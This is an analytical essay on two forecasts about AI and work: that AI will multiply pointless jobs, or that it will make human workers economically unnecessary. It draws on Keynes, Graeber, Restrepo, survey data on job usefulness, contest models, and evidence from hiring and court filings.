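# Will AI multiply meaningless jobs or make workers unnecessary?

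## The two forecasts and how they differ

Writers on the future of work have made two forecasts about what will happen if artificial intelligence (AI) becomes able to do most office work. In one, machines take over production and most people lose their jobs because they have nothing left to contribute. In the other, people stay employed but spend more and more of their time on work that nobody needs. The argument predates AI and goes back to a prediction about leisure.

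### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in what he called progressive countries would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years. He described "technological unemployment", the job losses that occur when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, as a temporary problem. In the long run, he expected societies to share out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. He also thought most people would be discontented with nothing to do, so some of the work in his forecast exists for the workers' sake.

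Keynes was roughly right about growth. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, put British output per person in 2011 at a little over five times its 1931 level. But Keynes was wrong about hours. *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (Benjamin Friedman, 2015) reports that the average American working week fell from 47 hours in 1930 to just under 39 in 1970. It then stopped falling, and was 38.5 hours in both 1980 and 2012.

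In *On the Phenomenon of Bullshit Jobs*, the anthropologist David Graeber (2013) accepted that technology could have delivered the fifteen-hour week. He argued that pointless jobs had filled the time saved, meaning work that the people doing it secretly believe is unnecessary. As farms, factories and domestic service shed workers, administration grew, and so did industries such as telemarketing and corporate law. A profit-seeking firm should not pay for work it does not need, so Graeber proposed a "moral and political" explanation, that the ruling class fears a population with free time and benefits from the belief that hard work is a virtue in itself.

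The evidence for this history is thin. Graeber relied on a count of American occupations, and the count is sound. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational changes* (2006) shows that white-collar and service occupations grew from 24 per cent of employment in 1910 to 75 per cent in 2000. But those occupations include nurses, teachers and engineers as well as telemarketers, so their growth does not measure how much work is useless. In a 2021 paper summarised by the University of Cambridge, Soffia, Wood and Burchell tested the claim that pointless jobs are multiplying. The share of European Union workers who rarely or never felt they were doing useful work fell from 7.8 per cent in 2005 to 4.8 per cent in 2015. The surveys behind these figures cover only ten years and record workers' feelings, not their output, so they cannot settle what happened over the century.

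Two other explanations for the missing leisure do not depend on pointless jobs. Friedman blames inequality. Real median family income in the United States grew by 2.8 per cent a year from 1947 to 1973 but by only about 0.3 per cent a year over the following four decades, so most families never received the gains that were supposed to let them work shorter hours. The working week stopped shrinking at roughly the same time. Crafts finds that much of the leisure did arrive, but late in life. A British man aged 20 in 2011 could expect 58 per cent more lifetime hours of leisure and unpaid household work than one in 1931, and over two-thirds of the extra hours fell in retirement. Graeber may still be right that many pointless jobs exist, but he did not show that they took the place of the leisure Keynes predicted.

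### Jobs without substance

Lawrence Lundy-Bryan, who signs himself Lawrence and invests in computing hardware, applied Graeber's idea to AI in *What happens if mass unemployment never arrives*, an essay of 5 March 2025 in his newsletter, *State of the Future*. He described three ways things could go if AI improves fast, all of them with high economic growth:

- Mass unemployment leads to social breakdown.
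- Mass unemployment leads to a new social contract with a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.
- Unemployment stays limited, and people do "performative work".

His essay is about performative work. Although he does not expect people to outperform machines, he expects politics to block mass automation, because elected politicians need votes and unelected ones need their citizens to have jobs. He predicts that by the late 2020s, office workers in developed countries will mainly oversee AI systems. They will approve decisions because regulation or fear of liability requires it, and will rarely override them. They might be genuinely engaged for two hours of an eight-hour day.

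The essay is a sketch, half of it jokes, and Lawrence offers almost no data beyond the remark that unemployment was low while productivity figures looked puzzling. He is also inconsistent about the odds, giving social breakdown a high probability and then saying there will be no great automation. But the forecast does not depend on him. The strongest version is that output could grow without most people's work, but employers and governments have their own reasons to keep people on the payroll. Employment would then stay high while the work itself became meaningless.

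The philosopher John Danaher makes a similar but distinct claim in *AI won't steal your job, just make it meaningless*. He expects technology to remove the parts of a job that give people purpose. A job can lose meaning in this way and still be useful. A translator who now only corrects machine drafts may find the work dreary, but the client may still need the corrections.

### Production without people

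The forecast that production will stop needing people uses some terms from economics. A worker's **marginal product** is the extra output an employer gets by adding that worker and changing nothing else. If a bakery makes 300 loaves a day with four bakers and 360 with five, the fifth baker's marginal product is 60 loaves. In a competitive market, the wage tends towards the value of the marginal product, since an employer who pays more loses money on the hire, and one who pays less loses the worker to a rival. Actual wages can be higher or lower because bargaining, law and habit also affect them. In the extreme case of a job that is pointless to the employer, the worker is paid a wage for a marginal product of zero.

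The **labour share** is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of machines and other capital. It can fall while wages rise, so a falling labour share does not prove that workers are getting poorer. Suppose national income grows from 100 to 300, and the amount workers receive grows from 60 to 90. Their pay has risen by half, although their share has fallen from 60 to 30 per cent. According to the Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* (2026), the American labour share has declined 10 per cent since the early 2000s. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling share accounted for 16 per cent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. Their estimate depends on a model of a competitive economy.

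The most rigorous version of the forecast is *We Won't be Missed* (2025), by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who has sat on an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic since May 2025. He assumes that computing power grows without limit and that we reach artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with computers, given enough computing power. Machines then take on all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and advancing science. People may join in or keep to other work, such as hospitality and live performance. They still earn wages, because computing power spent on replacing them is not available for anything else. But the cost of replacing them caps those wages. If a computer can do an hour of somebody's work for five dollars, nobody has a reason to pay that person six. Output keeps growing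 with the supply of computers while wages stay under their cap, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped today, but that in the AGI world nobody would miss them.

In Restrepo's model, workers become obsolete but not unemployed, because wages adjust until everyone has work. Total wages even end up at least as high as before AGI if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, though Restrepo concedes that the proof fails if people must also compete with machines for other finite resources. Mass unemployment requires a further assumption, for instance that replacing workers becomes so cheap that the capped wage falls below what a person can live on or what the law allows an employer to pay.

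In *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, a *Fortune* article on the paper, Lichtenberg (2026) combined the two forecasts by suggesting that much human work might survive because it is not important enough to automate. That is true of Restrepo's model, but "not important" there means not important for growth. Diners want waiters and audiences want actors, so a waiter in that economy is not doing a pointless job.

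### Having a job and being needed

The forecasts look like opposites if the only measure is whether a person has a paid job. It helps to also ask whether output, paid or unpaid, would fall if that person stopped working.

| | Needed | Not needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Employed** | An electrician who installs solar panels | One of the three clerks it took, in Graeber's example, to sell a piece of meat in a Soviet department store |
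| **Not employed** | A parent who looks after small children at home without pay | A former mail sorter who can do nothing that a machine would not do more cheaply |

Pointless employment and permanent mass unemployment are both in the right-hand column. Output would not fall if the surplus clerk left, just as it did not fall when the mail sorter left, but the clerk still draws a wage. A judge therefore cannot use the unemployment rate to determine whether people are still needed. The rate can be low when work is useful or when a great deal of it is useless. A high rate is ambiguous too, because many people can be out of work while plenty of wants go unmet, as happened during the slump in which Keynes wrote.

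Restrepo's workers don't fit the table well, because the need for workers is a matter of degree. Each of them adds something to output, so no single job is pointless, but all of them together add so little to an enormous total that it would barely fall without them. Economic relevance is how much output would fall if people stopped working, and it can shrink for a whole workforce even while each worker is still worth a wage.

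### Useful new work

Neither forecast gives much weight to the most familiar outcome, in which people move into new work that somebody wants. The **lump-of-labour fallacy** is economists' name for the belief that there is a fixed amount of work, so that every task a machine takes leaves less for people. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) measured how much new work appears by tracking the job titles that the US Census Bureau added to its reference lists over eight decades. The Bureau added "Technician, fingernail" in 2000 and "Solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018. Specialties that first appeared after 1940 made up around three-fifths of employment in 2018, according to *The race between automation and new work* in Microeconomic Insights.

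A newer study by the same economists uses a later baseline, 1970. The Stone Center reports that between 2011 and 2023, 18 per cent of American workers held jobs that had first appeared since then. They earned more than similar workers in older occupations, and the premium was four times as large where the new work came from new technology. Employers evidently found those skills scarce and worth paying for, which counts against the idea that new jobs are mostly pointless. But higher pay does not show that society gained from the new jobs, which once included telemarketing.

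This record refutes the claim that work must run out, but it cannot show that the next new tasks will go to people. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that automation may also create new tasks for machines, which they have no way to measure. They also find signs that automation has reduced demand for labour more strongly over the past four decades, while the innovations that raise demand have not strengthened to match, but they consider their measures too rough for a firm conclusion. Lawrence argues that earlier machines moved people from physical work to routine mental work and then to more abstract work, and he cannot see what kind of work would come next if AI can write, analyse and code. That is weak evidence that no such work will appear, since few people in 1940 would have pictured the solar electrician. A machine that could learn each new task as soon as it appeared would be a stronger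 reason for concern, because the record since 1940 contains nothing like it.

### What a judge of the forecasts has to decide

The near term, for the purpose of judging these forecasts, is the five years to the end of 2031. Lawrence's prediction about office work falls inside that period. Restrepo describes where an economy ends up eventually and gives no date. So both could come true, with hollow jobs first and economic irrelevance later, and useful new work could appear alongside either of them in other occupations. Estimating how far each has gone by 2031 means answering seven questions:

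1. How can anyone tell that a job is pointless, and is it pointless to the employer or to society?
2. By what routes could AI add pointless work, when its obvious use is to remove work?
3. Why would an employer or a government go on paying people it does not need?
4. What do the figures for employment, wages and the labour share show so far?
5. When would machines do most production more cheaply than people, and what would be left for people to do?
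6. Does a job that nobody needs give its holder any bargaining power, meaning the ability to win concessions by threatening to withhold something?
7. Would a state that no longer depended on its people's work still have reasons to look after them?

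## How to tell whether a job is pointless

### Graeber's definition and five types

In *Bullshit Jobs*, Graeber (2018) defined a pointless job as paid work so useless or harmful that even the person doing it cannot justify its existence, though the job obliges them to pretend otherwise. In *Alienation Is Not ‘Bullshit’*, Soffia, Wood and Burchell (2021) interpret this to mean that a job is pointless if it doesn't supply something people want, even if it makes money for the employer.

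Graeber built his categories from stories. He told Romeo, in *Nearly Half of You Reading This Have Bullshit Jobs*, that he had asked his 68,000 Twitter followers about their most pointless job, received hundreds of accounts and sorted them into five types:

- Flunkies make somebody else look important. One receptionist got a single phone call a day, but an office without a receptionist does not look like a real company.
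- Goons do aggressive or manipulative work that an employer wants only because its rivals have people doing it. Graeber's examples are telemarketers and corporate lawyers.
- Duct tapers clean up after a fault that the organisation could simply fix. A man at Graeber's university seemed to spend his whole time apologising because the carpenter could not come to mend the shelves.
- Box tickers produce paperwork that takes the place of action. A performance officer in a British council, whom Love, in *Why do so many people think they are in a bullshit job?*, quotes from the book, supplied his managers with "meaningless numbers that give the illusion of control".
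- Taskmasters supervise people who do not need it. Several middle managers wrote that their teams were already doing the work, so they invented forms for them to fill in.

People who answer a call for stories about pointless jobs usually have one to report, so the stories cannot show how common such jobs are. The types also mix two complaints. The receptionist's employer could probably do without her, whereas the telemarketer's employer would lose sales but everyone else would be better off. The duct taper is harder to classify. Complaints would pile up if he left, but nobody would need him if the university hired a second carpenter. His job is pointless only if one assumes that the university could do so.

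### Three tests

It is easier to keep these complaints apart with three tests, which can give different answers for the same job:

- The employer's test: would the employer's output fall if the work stopped?
- The social test: would society as a whole lose anything if the work stopped?
- The worker's test: does the person doing the job find it useless?

Suppose a lawyer defends a drinks company in a trademark dispute. Each side spends £1 million on equally skilled lawyers, but the judge would reach the same verdict if each spent £200,000. Her job is useful by the employer's test, because her law firm bills for her hours and her client would probably lose if she alone stopped.

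The social test gives a different answer. If she stopped and her opponent carried on, money would move from one company to the other, which is no loss to society as a whole. But this is a positional contest, in which each side's effort mostly cancels the other's, so we have to imagine both sides cutting back together. The court's verdict would then stay the same, and £1.6 million worth of skilled work would be free for something else. Most of her work is therefore pointless to society, though some is useful because a court needs somebody to put each side's case and other companies benefit from knowing what the law allows.

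By the worker's test, whether legal work is pointless depends on whom one asks. Graeber wrote about an old school friend, a corporate lawyer in New York, who thought his own job should not exist. Graeber was not sure he had ever met a corporate lawyer who disagreed. But when Soffia and colleagues analysed survey answers from European employees, only 1.3 per cent of legal, social and cultural professionals rarely or never felt that they were doing useful work. That category is much broader than corporate law, so Graeber could be right about the lawyers he had met, but he could be right about the legal profession in general only if nearly everyone else in the category felt that their work was useful.

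Graeber relied on the worker's test because he thought nobody could measure social value objectively and the person doing the job was the best available judge. He admitted to Romeo that workers can be wrong. He expected their mistakes to hide pointless jobs, since people more readily believe a useless job is useful than the reverse. One of his informants, who worked on efficiency at a bank, said the bank could replace 80 per cent of its staff with machines or simply drop them, and that only a fifth of those people knew it.

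Workers can also think a useful job is pointless. In the same European data, 9.7 per cent of refuse workers and others in elementary jobs felt that their work was rarely or never useful, compared with 1.9 per cent of business and administration professionals. Graeber listed refuse collection among the jobs that society would miss at once. If he was right, some of the people who consider their work useless are doing work that society needs, so the number of workers who hold that opinion is not a lower limit on the number of pointless jobs.

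### What workers say about their jobs

The four best-known figures all come from answers that people gave in 2015, and they range from 5 to 37 per cent.

The highest figure is from the polling company YouGov, which asked British workers whether their job was making a meaningful contribution to the world. Thirty-seven per cent said it was not, 50 per cent said it was, and 13 per cent were unsure. YouGov's *One quarter of Americans think their jobs are meaningless* (2015) has a figure of 24 per cent for the United States.

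Dur and van Lent, in *Socially Useless Jobs* (2019), used a long-running international survey that includes the statement "My job is useful to society". In 2015 more than 27,000 workers in 37 countries responded to it. About 8 per cent disagreed, close to 75 per cent agreed and 17 per cent did neither. (The figure of 47 countries that often accompanies the 8 per cent covers all four rounds of the survey since 1989.)

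Soffia and colleagues' figure of 4.8 per cent comes from the European Working Conditions Survey. Its interviewers visited almost 30,000 employees at home in 28 countries and asked how often they felt they were doing useful work.

The sociologist Simon Walo (2023) analysed a similar American survey of 1,811 people. According to the University of Zurich's *Many people feel their jobs are pointless*, 19 per cent rarely or never felt they were making a positive impact on community and society.

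Comparing answers from the same country in the same year shows how much depends on the question:

| Workers, 2015 | What they had to judge | Share who found the job useless | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Whether the job makes a meaningful contribution to the world | 37% | YouGov |
| United Kingdom | Whether the job is useful to society | 10% | Dur and van Lent |
| United Kingdom and Ireland | How often they feel they are doing useful work | 5.6% | Soffia and colleagues |
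| United States | Whether the job makes a meaningful contribution to the world | 24% | YouGov |
| United States | How often they feel they make a positive impact on community and society | 19% | University of Zurich |

The share of British workers who considered their own jobs useless was 37 per cent in the YouGov survey and 6 per cent in the European one, and most of that gap must come from the surveys themselves. YouGov's question was very demanding because it asked about contributing to the world. A bookkeeper for a chain of bakeries may be sure that the bakeries need her and still doubt that she contributes much to the world. The European question is easier to say yes to, because it doesn't specify whom the work is useful to. Dur told Love that this difference in wording may explain why Walo's figure is higher, since Walo's respondents had to think about society and their community.

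The researchers also had to decide how to count lukewarm answers. Soffia and colleagues counted people who "sometimes" felt useful as having useful jobs. Dur and van Lent did not count the 17 per cent who neither agreed nor disagreed, and including them would have raised the total from 8 to 25 per cent. Small changes of wording also matter, even within one survey. Fabian Dekker used the statement "I doubt the importance of my work" from the same European survey and got 9 per cent for the United Kingdom. Some people may also find it harder to call their job useless to an interviewer in their home.

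Dur and van Lent's statement is the closest match to the social test, because it mentions society and does not require a grand contribution. Responses to it are still only opinions, and Dur and van Lent say their data cannot show how much labour an economy wastes.

### Scale and growth

Graeber first guessed that 20 to 50 per cent of jobs were pointless, and later claimed that society could do without at least half of all work. To reach that figure, he added 37 per cent of the remaining jobs to YouGov's 37 per cent, on the grounds that these extra jobs only support pointless ones, as a security guard's job at a telemarketing firm does. (He put the total at slightly over 50 per cent, but it comes to about 60.) If the guard thinks that guarding the building is useful, though, counting the job as pointless breaks Graeber's own rule that workers are the best judges of their jobs.

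Without that addition, his estimate rests mainly on the survey with the most demanding question. In the academic studies, between 5 and 19 per cent of workers find their jobs useless. That is still millions of people, but they are a minority in every occupation that Soffia and colleagues could distinguish. The highest share was 15 per cent, among labourers in mining, construction, manufacturing and transport.

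His claim about growth is weaker. Graeber wrote that there was "every reason to believe" the share had been rising rapidly, citing a breakdown of American employment by the library scientist Robert Taylor. It shows that waiters, barbers, sales clerks and similar workers stayed at around 20 per cent of the workforce for over a century while "information" jobs multiplied. But Taylor's figures stop in 1990 and, like the count of occupations in Graeber's essay, include many useful jobs such as teaching. Graeber then assumed that most information workers think their jobs make little difference. The European figures contradict this, since only 2.8 per cent of general and keyboard clerks felt their work was rarely or never useful.

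Surveys that asked the same question over time do not show rapid growth either. In Dur and van Lent's data, the share was 6 per cent in 1989, 10 per cent in 1997, 6 per cent in 2005 and 8 per cent in 2015. The European share fell over the decade to 2015. The paper gives the starting figure as 7.8 per cent in its text and 7.2 per cent in one of its tables.

The newer evidence comes from opinion polls. In the United States, 22 per cent of workers called their job meaningless in 2021, according to iHeart's *Almost a quarter of us think our job is meaningless* (2021), slightly below YouGov's 2015 figure. Big Issue's *Millions of Brits think their jobs are 'meaningless'* describes a later YouGov poll of 5,889 people in Britain, in which 33 per cent said their job made no meaningful contribution to the world, against 37 per cent in 2015. Another YouGov poll asked British workers how meaningful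 their job was, and 26 per cent said it lacked meaning, but only 9 per cent chose "not meaningful at all".

These polls are too rough to prove a decline, but they don't support the idea of a rapid rise. They also reveal little about AI, because the detailed surveys all date from before employers had chatbots that could write a report. A change over time in a survey that has kept its wording is a better test of the forecast of hollow jobs in 2031 than the level in any single survey. Even then, a recession could produce a false alarm. Dur and van Lent found that more workers call their jobs useless when the economy is weak, perhaps because of **labour hoarding**, where firms keep more staff than they need in a slump so that they have them when business recovers.

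### Bad jobs or bad bosses

Soffia and colleagues found that manual workers are the most likely to consider their jobs useless, and that senior officials and professionals are among the least likely. This contradicts Graeber, who expected pointless jobs to cluster in finance, law, administration and marketing. Graeber also thought student debt was driving young graduates into pointless jobs, but it does not seem to matter. Among young British workers, 7.2 per cent of graduates found their work useless, compared with 14.6 per cent of non-graduates.

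Walo drew a different conclusion from the American data. Among people with equally routine work, equal autonomy and equally good managers, those in sales or in business and finance were more than twice as likely as others to call their jobs socially useless. Managers and office assistants were also more likely to do so, but by a smaller margin. Law was the only occupation on Graeber's list that didn't fit this pattern.

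The two findings can be reconciled. Cleaners and assembly workers often have dull tasks and little say in how they do them, which may lower their opinion of the work. Offices are usually more pleasant, which may hide doubts about the work's purpose. If so, manual jobs would rank worst in a simple comparison, and some office jobs would rank worst in one that adjusts for working conditions. Dur and van Lent's list of the twenty occupations with the most doubters includes marketing professionals, finance managers and economists, as well as assemblers and machine operators.

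To explain why people find their work useless, Soffia and colleagues examined nearly 60 job features. Having a boss who respects you as a person was most closely linked to finding your work useful, followed closely by being able to apply your own ideas. The correlations were moderate, around 0.32, where 1 is a perfect match. They concluded that bad management prevents people in valuable jobs from seeing what they contribute. Dur and van Lent had found no link between management quality and useless jobs, but they compared national averages for manufacturing in 14 countries, which are a poor measure of how individual workers are managed.

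The management explanation is also uncertain, because unhappy people may rate both their boss and their job poorly, and surveying each person only once cannot rule that out. But if the explanation is even partly right, an employer could make people feel more useless just by using AI to take away their discretion, even if what they produce stays the same.

### How a useful job can lose its meaning

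Danaher worried that technology would remove the satisfying parts of a job. The economist Joshua Gans thinks a job can lose meaning even if the worker keeps doing exactly the same tasks. In *Replaceable but Employed* (2026), he models workers who care both about producing something useful and about making a difference by doing it themselves.

The second of these depends on how the worker compares her work with what would have happened without her. The better the alternative, the smaller her contribution seems. Suppose a translator produces a text worth 100 to its readers, who would otherwise have had a clumsy version worth 40. She adds 60. Then a company demonstrates a machine that can produce a version worth 90. Her text is still worth 100, but she now adds only 10. This can happen even if nobody installs the machine, as long as she knows about it and believes it works.

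Who bears the loss depends on whether her wage adjusts. Suppose she accepted £800 a week because her pride in making a difference was worth another £200 to her, and that pride is now worth only £50. If wages adjust fully, her employer bears the loss, because it has to pay £950 to keep the job as attractive as before. If her contract keeps her pay at £800, she bears it. Her loss is limited, because she will leave once the job is worse than her next-best option.

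The higher wage can then lead the firm to replace her with a machine. If the machine costs £900 a week, after allowing for its poorer translations, it is more expensive than she is at £800 but cheaper at £950, even though it has not improved. This gives its developer a reason to advertise. In an earlier summary of the paper, Gans noted that a public demonstration can create demand for a machine by lowering the value of human work. Translators at firms that never buy the machine also lose some of their pride, and the developer does not pay for that loss.

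Dur and van Lent found that people who care about being useful but consider their job useless are much less satisfied, and that the gap hardly changes after accounting for pay. Employers don't seem to compensate them, which suggests that workers would bear much of the loss in Gans's model. This is an indirect test, though, because these people's jobs may have been meaningless from the start.

There is less evidence for the main mechanism. SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026), a blog post on the paper, mentions a 2024 study of twenty European countries by Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev. They linked the average growth in industrial robots between 2005 and 2020, a rise of 389 per cent, to a 3.5 per cent loss of meaningfulness for the average worker. That is a small effect for a very large increase, and because those robots were in use, the study cannot show what happens when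 workers merely hear about a machine. Horwath's *Why Is Everyone In Tech So Sad?* (2026) describes office workers who have begun to suspect that their work was always pointless. His account is anecdotal, and it concerns a different belief from the one in the model, where Gans's translator knows that the text is useful but doubts whether it has to come from her.

The translator's job is not pointless by the employer's test or the social test, since somebody or something has to produce the translation. A job is pointless if the work could stop without loss, while a worker is replaceable if the work has to continue but a machine could do it. The two forecasts are easy to confuse because a replaceable person who is still employed may feel as superfluous as one whose job serves no purpose.

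Two surveys from 2026 suggest that many people have this kind of meaning to lose. SmarterArticles reports that the pollster More in Common surveyed 8,234 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India for the researcher Julian Jacobs. A third of workers did their jobs for intrinsic reasons, and one in five would refuse to leave even for a guaranteed income of 120 per cent of their salary. The same post describes a study in *Frontiers in Public Health* that surveyed technology workers twice. Workers who saw a risk of losing their jobs to AI tended to overwork in self-defence and burn out, and the effect was strongest among those who found their work most meaningful.

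The first result depends on a hypothetical offer, and people may be less willing to turn down real money. Neither survey measures whether the work is useful. People can be fond of a pointless job because they like their colleagues, and Graeber estimated that about 6 per cent of workers find their work meaningless but are happy anyway.

### Pointless jobs and badly paid jobs

Graeber complained that people often confused pointless jobs with merely unpleasant ones. A university cleaner may get low pay and little respect, but the university would be in trouble without her. A pointless job can come with a good salary and an impressive title. AI could create more bad jobs without creating any pointless ones. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) model how that might happen in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*.

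In their model, the employer sees the result of the work but cannot see how much care went into it. Careful work always succeeds. Careless work succeeds with probability *q*, and the employer can withhold pay for a failure but cannot fine the worker. Write *H* for what careful effort costs the worker, *L* for what careless effort costs, and *w* for the pay for a success. The worker will take care only if *w* − *H* is at least as large as *qw* − *L*, which means that

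*w* ≥ (*H* − *L*) / (1 − *q*).

How much an employer must pay for good work depends on how much more effort it takes than passable work. Fahn and colleagues assume that AI makes both easier, but reduces the effort of passable work by more. The gap in effort then widens, so employers must pay more for good work even though it has become easier to do.

In an invented example that fits their assumptions, a success is worth £200, careless work succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and the worker has no other source of income.

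| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of careful effort to the worker | £30 | £28 |
| Cost of careless effort to the worker | £20 | £12 |
| Pay needed for careful work | £50 | £80 |
| Employer's profit from careful work | £150 | £120 |
| Employer's average profit from careless work at the lowest acceptable pay | £140 | £148 |

Before AI, the employer makes more profit from a good job that pays £50 for careful work, but with AI it makes more from a bad job that pays £12 for passable work. The worker's gain, after subtracting the cost of the effort, falls from £20 to nothing. The employer's profit also falls, from £150 to £148, but it can't go back to the old arrangement because careful work now costs £80. Fahn and colleagues add that if good jobs become less profitable, firms may advertise fewer vacancies, which leaves workers with worse alternatives and makes bad jobs easier to fill.

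The conclusion depends on the assumption that AI reduces the cost of careless work more than that of careful work. This assumption draws on experiments in tasks such as writing and customer support, in which AI helped weaker workers most. If AI reduced both costs by the same amount, as better systems might well do, the gap would not widen and the pay needed for good work would stay at £50. The model provides no estimate of how many jobs are at risk.

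Even the bad job in this example produces £160 of output on average, so the employer would miss it. The person doing it might still find it useless. Fahn and colleagues describe bad jobs as narrow and standardised, with little room for judgement, and people who cannot use their own ideas at work are among the most likely to say in surveys that their work is useless.

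## How AI can add pointless work

Employers usually buy AI to get rid of work, so anyone who predicts that it will add pointless work has to explain where that work comes from. Rivals might use AI output against each other, people might have to check and repair what machines produce, or organisations might ask for more of anything that has become easy to produce. This extra work creates jobs only if people do it. If one machine writes a thousand unnecessary letters and another machine reads them, they waste electricity without giving anyone a pointless job.

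### Contests between rivals

The standard model of a positional contest, such as the trademark dispute, goes back to two papers that the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1975 and 1980, according to *One Node, Two Roles* (2026). Suppose *n* rivals compete for a prize worth *V*, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of everybody's spending. A rival that spends *x*, when all of them together spend *X*, can expect to gain

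*Vx*/*X* − *x*.

An extra dollar raises its chance of winning by (*X* − *x*)/*X*², so it pays to go on spending until *V*(*X* − *x*)/*X*² has fallen to 1. If the rivals are all alike, *X* equals *nx*, and each of them spends

*x* = (*n* − 1)*V* / *n*².

If two companies compete for a licence worth $100,000 and each spends $25,000, each has an even chance of winning. Their chances would be the same if each spent $1,000, and both would be richer, but then either could gain by spending more.

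The formula does not include the cost of a unit of effort, which only determines how much effort the money buys. If the companies argue their case in written filings that cost $500 each, they submit 100 between them. Then AI cuts the cost of a filing to $50. Each company could submit the same 50 filings and save $22,500, but its rival would have an incentive to submit more. They end up spending $25,000 each again, now on 1,000 filings between them, and the odds are still even. An official who needs 20 minutes to read a filing now has 333 hours of reading instead of 33.

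The official can automate the reading too. Suppose a system reads everything and passes on one filing in twenty.

| | Before AI | AI writes the filings | AI also reads them first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a filing | $500 | $50 | $50 |
| Filings from both companies | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Spending by both companies | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Official's reading time | 33 hours | 333 hours | 17 hours |

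So the official's extra work can disappear as quickly as it came. The companies' spending stays the same, but the number of people it keeps busy can change. If a $500 filing used to take a legal assistant ten hours at $50 an hour, the two companies were paying for 1,000 hours of work. They still pay for 1,000 hours if the $50 spent on each new filing buys an hour of the assistant's time to correct a machine's draft, but they pay for none if it is a software company's fee.

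The waste also depends on how strongly the official rewards volume. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) uses a more general contest, in which an effort of *e* counts as *qe*<sup>*r*</sup>, where *q* is the contestant's efficiency and *r* measures how much extra effort adds. Doubling everyone's *q* does not change the odds, so a better tool that all the rivals have gives none of them an advantage. But if *r* falls from 1 to one half, perhaps because the official starts to ignore repetition, two equal rivals spend only $12,500 each.

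The example also assumes that both companies get AI at the same time and that nobody else enters. If only one of them can file for $50, it wins about 91 per cent of the time, and each spends only about $8,300, because the other company can see that it is outmatched. Newcomers would raise total spending. Ten equal rivals for the same licence would spend $90,000 between them. *One Node, Two Roles* cites an earlier result that fewer rivals enter a contest when entry costs more, so a tool that makes entry cheaper should attract more of them.

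### Job applications

Hiring already closely resembles the last column of the table. Fortune (2026) reported that job seekers can pay about $20 for a tool that applies for jobs automatically. Applications through LinkedIn rose by more than 45 per cent in a year and averaged 11,000 a minute in June 2025, according to Fortune (2025). In *Recruiter Productivity*, written for the recruiting-software company Ashby, Perry (2026) analysed 109 million applications and found that employers received 291 per hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021.

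Employers have also automated their side of hiring. About 63 per cent of American applicants have had an interview with an AI system, according to Axios' *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn't* (2026).

Employers have fewer recruiters to read the extra applications, which suggests that people aren't doing all the reading. Gem's *Key takeaways from the 2026 Recruiting Benchmarks Report* (2026) puts recruiting teams at 14 per cent below their 2021 size, while each recruiter handles 93 per cent more applications. Together, those figures imply that the teams deal with about two-thirds more applications. Recruiting Headlines' *The Hire Standard* (2026) summarises European data from the software company Greenhouse, in which applications rose by 385 per cent between 2022 and 2025 while employers cut their recruiting teams by 57 per cent. Ashby, Gem and Greenhouse all sell recruiting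 software, so they have an interest in describing a flood of applications that recruiters can manage with the right tools. But they would be unlikely to invent a fall in the number of recruiters to exaggerate the burden.

AI isn't the only cause of the flood of applications. Perry's figures start almost two years before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and people also send more applications when jobs are scarce. Recruiters and managers spend 23.3 hours on interviews for each technical hire, up from 18 in 2021, but most of that increase came in 2022 and the figure has been stable since mid-2023, so chatbots can't explain much of it. The escalation may also have paused. Greenhouse's *The Hire Standard* (2026), which covers American employers, shows no growth in applications between January and August 2026, and the number per hire fell from 249 to 199.

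Applicants do most of the remaining human work, and they do it without pay. Some of that work is pointless because the employer isn't actively trying to fill the job. Axios reports Greenhouse's estimate that 18 to 22 per cent of the jobs advertised in a typical quarter are "ghost jobs" of this kind.

AI can also make a useful task pointless without adding any hours. Employers used to learn something about applicants from a carefully tailored cover letter, because writing one took effort and ability. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied an online labour platform that gave some workers a tool for writing cover letters. The letters became better tailored, but the correlation between tailoring and getting a reply fell by 52 per cent, and employers looked at work histories instead. Galdin (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same platform to simulate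 a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. This is a loss to society, and it would occur even if machines wrote every letter.

### Lawsuits without lawyers

Research funders face a similar surge in proposals, which *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026) links to AI. The best counts outside hiring come from the American federal courts, where it is much harder to automate the reading. Only Congress can add judges, and current guidance bars federal judges from using AI to draft opinions.

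Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, counted civil cases in which a non-prisoner had no lawyer. There were about 23,210 a year from 2005 to 2022, then 27,370 in 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports 29,323 more in 2026 by May. Almost all the growth came from plaintiffs, and it was concentrated in simple cases such as consumer credit disputes. Patent suits, which take years of expert work, hardly increased. This fits the version of the contest in which easier filing brings in new rivals.

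Each case also produces more paperwork. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, the motions, orders and other items on a court's record of a case. Cases without a lawyer averaged 23.3 entries in their first 180 days by mid-2025, up from 16.9 before AI. For cases with lawyers, the average rose from 18.2 to 22.5. The increase in cases with lawyers is closer to the contest in the table, because lawyers are writing against other lawyers, but Shah and Levy found activity rising on both sides at once and no sign that one was reacting to the other.

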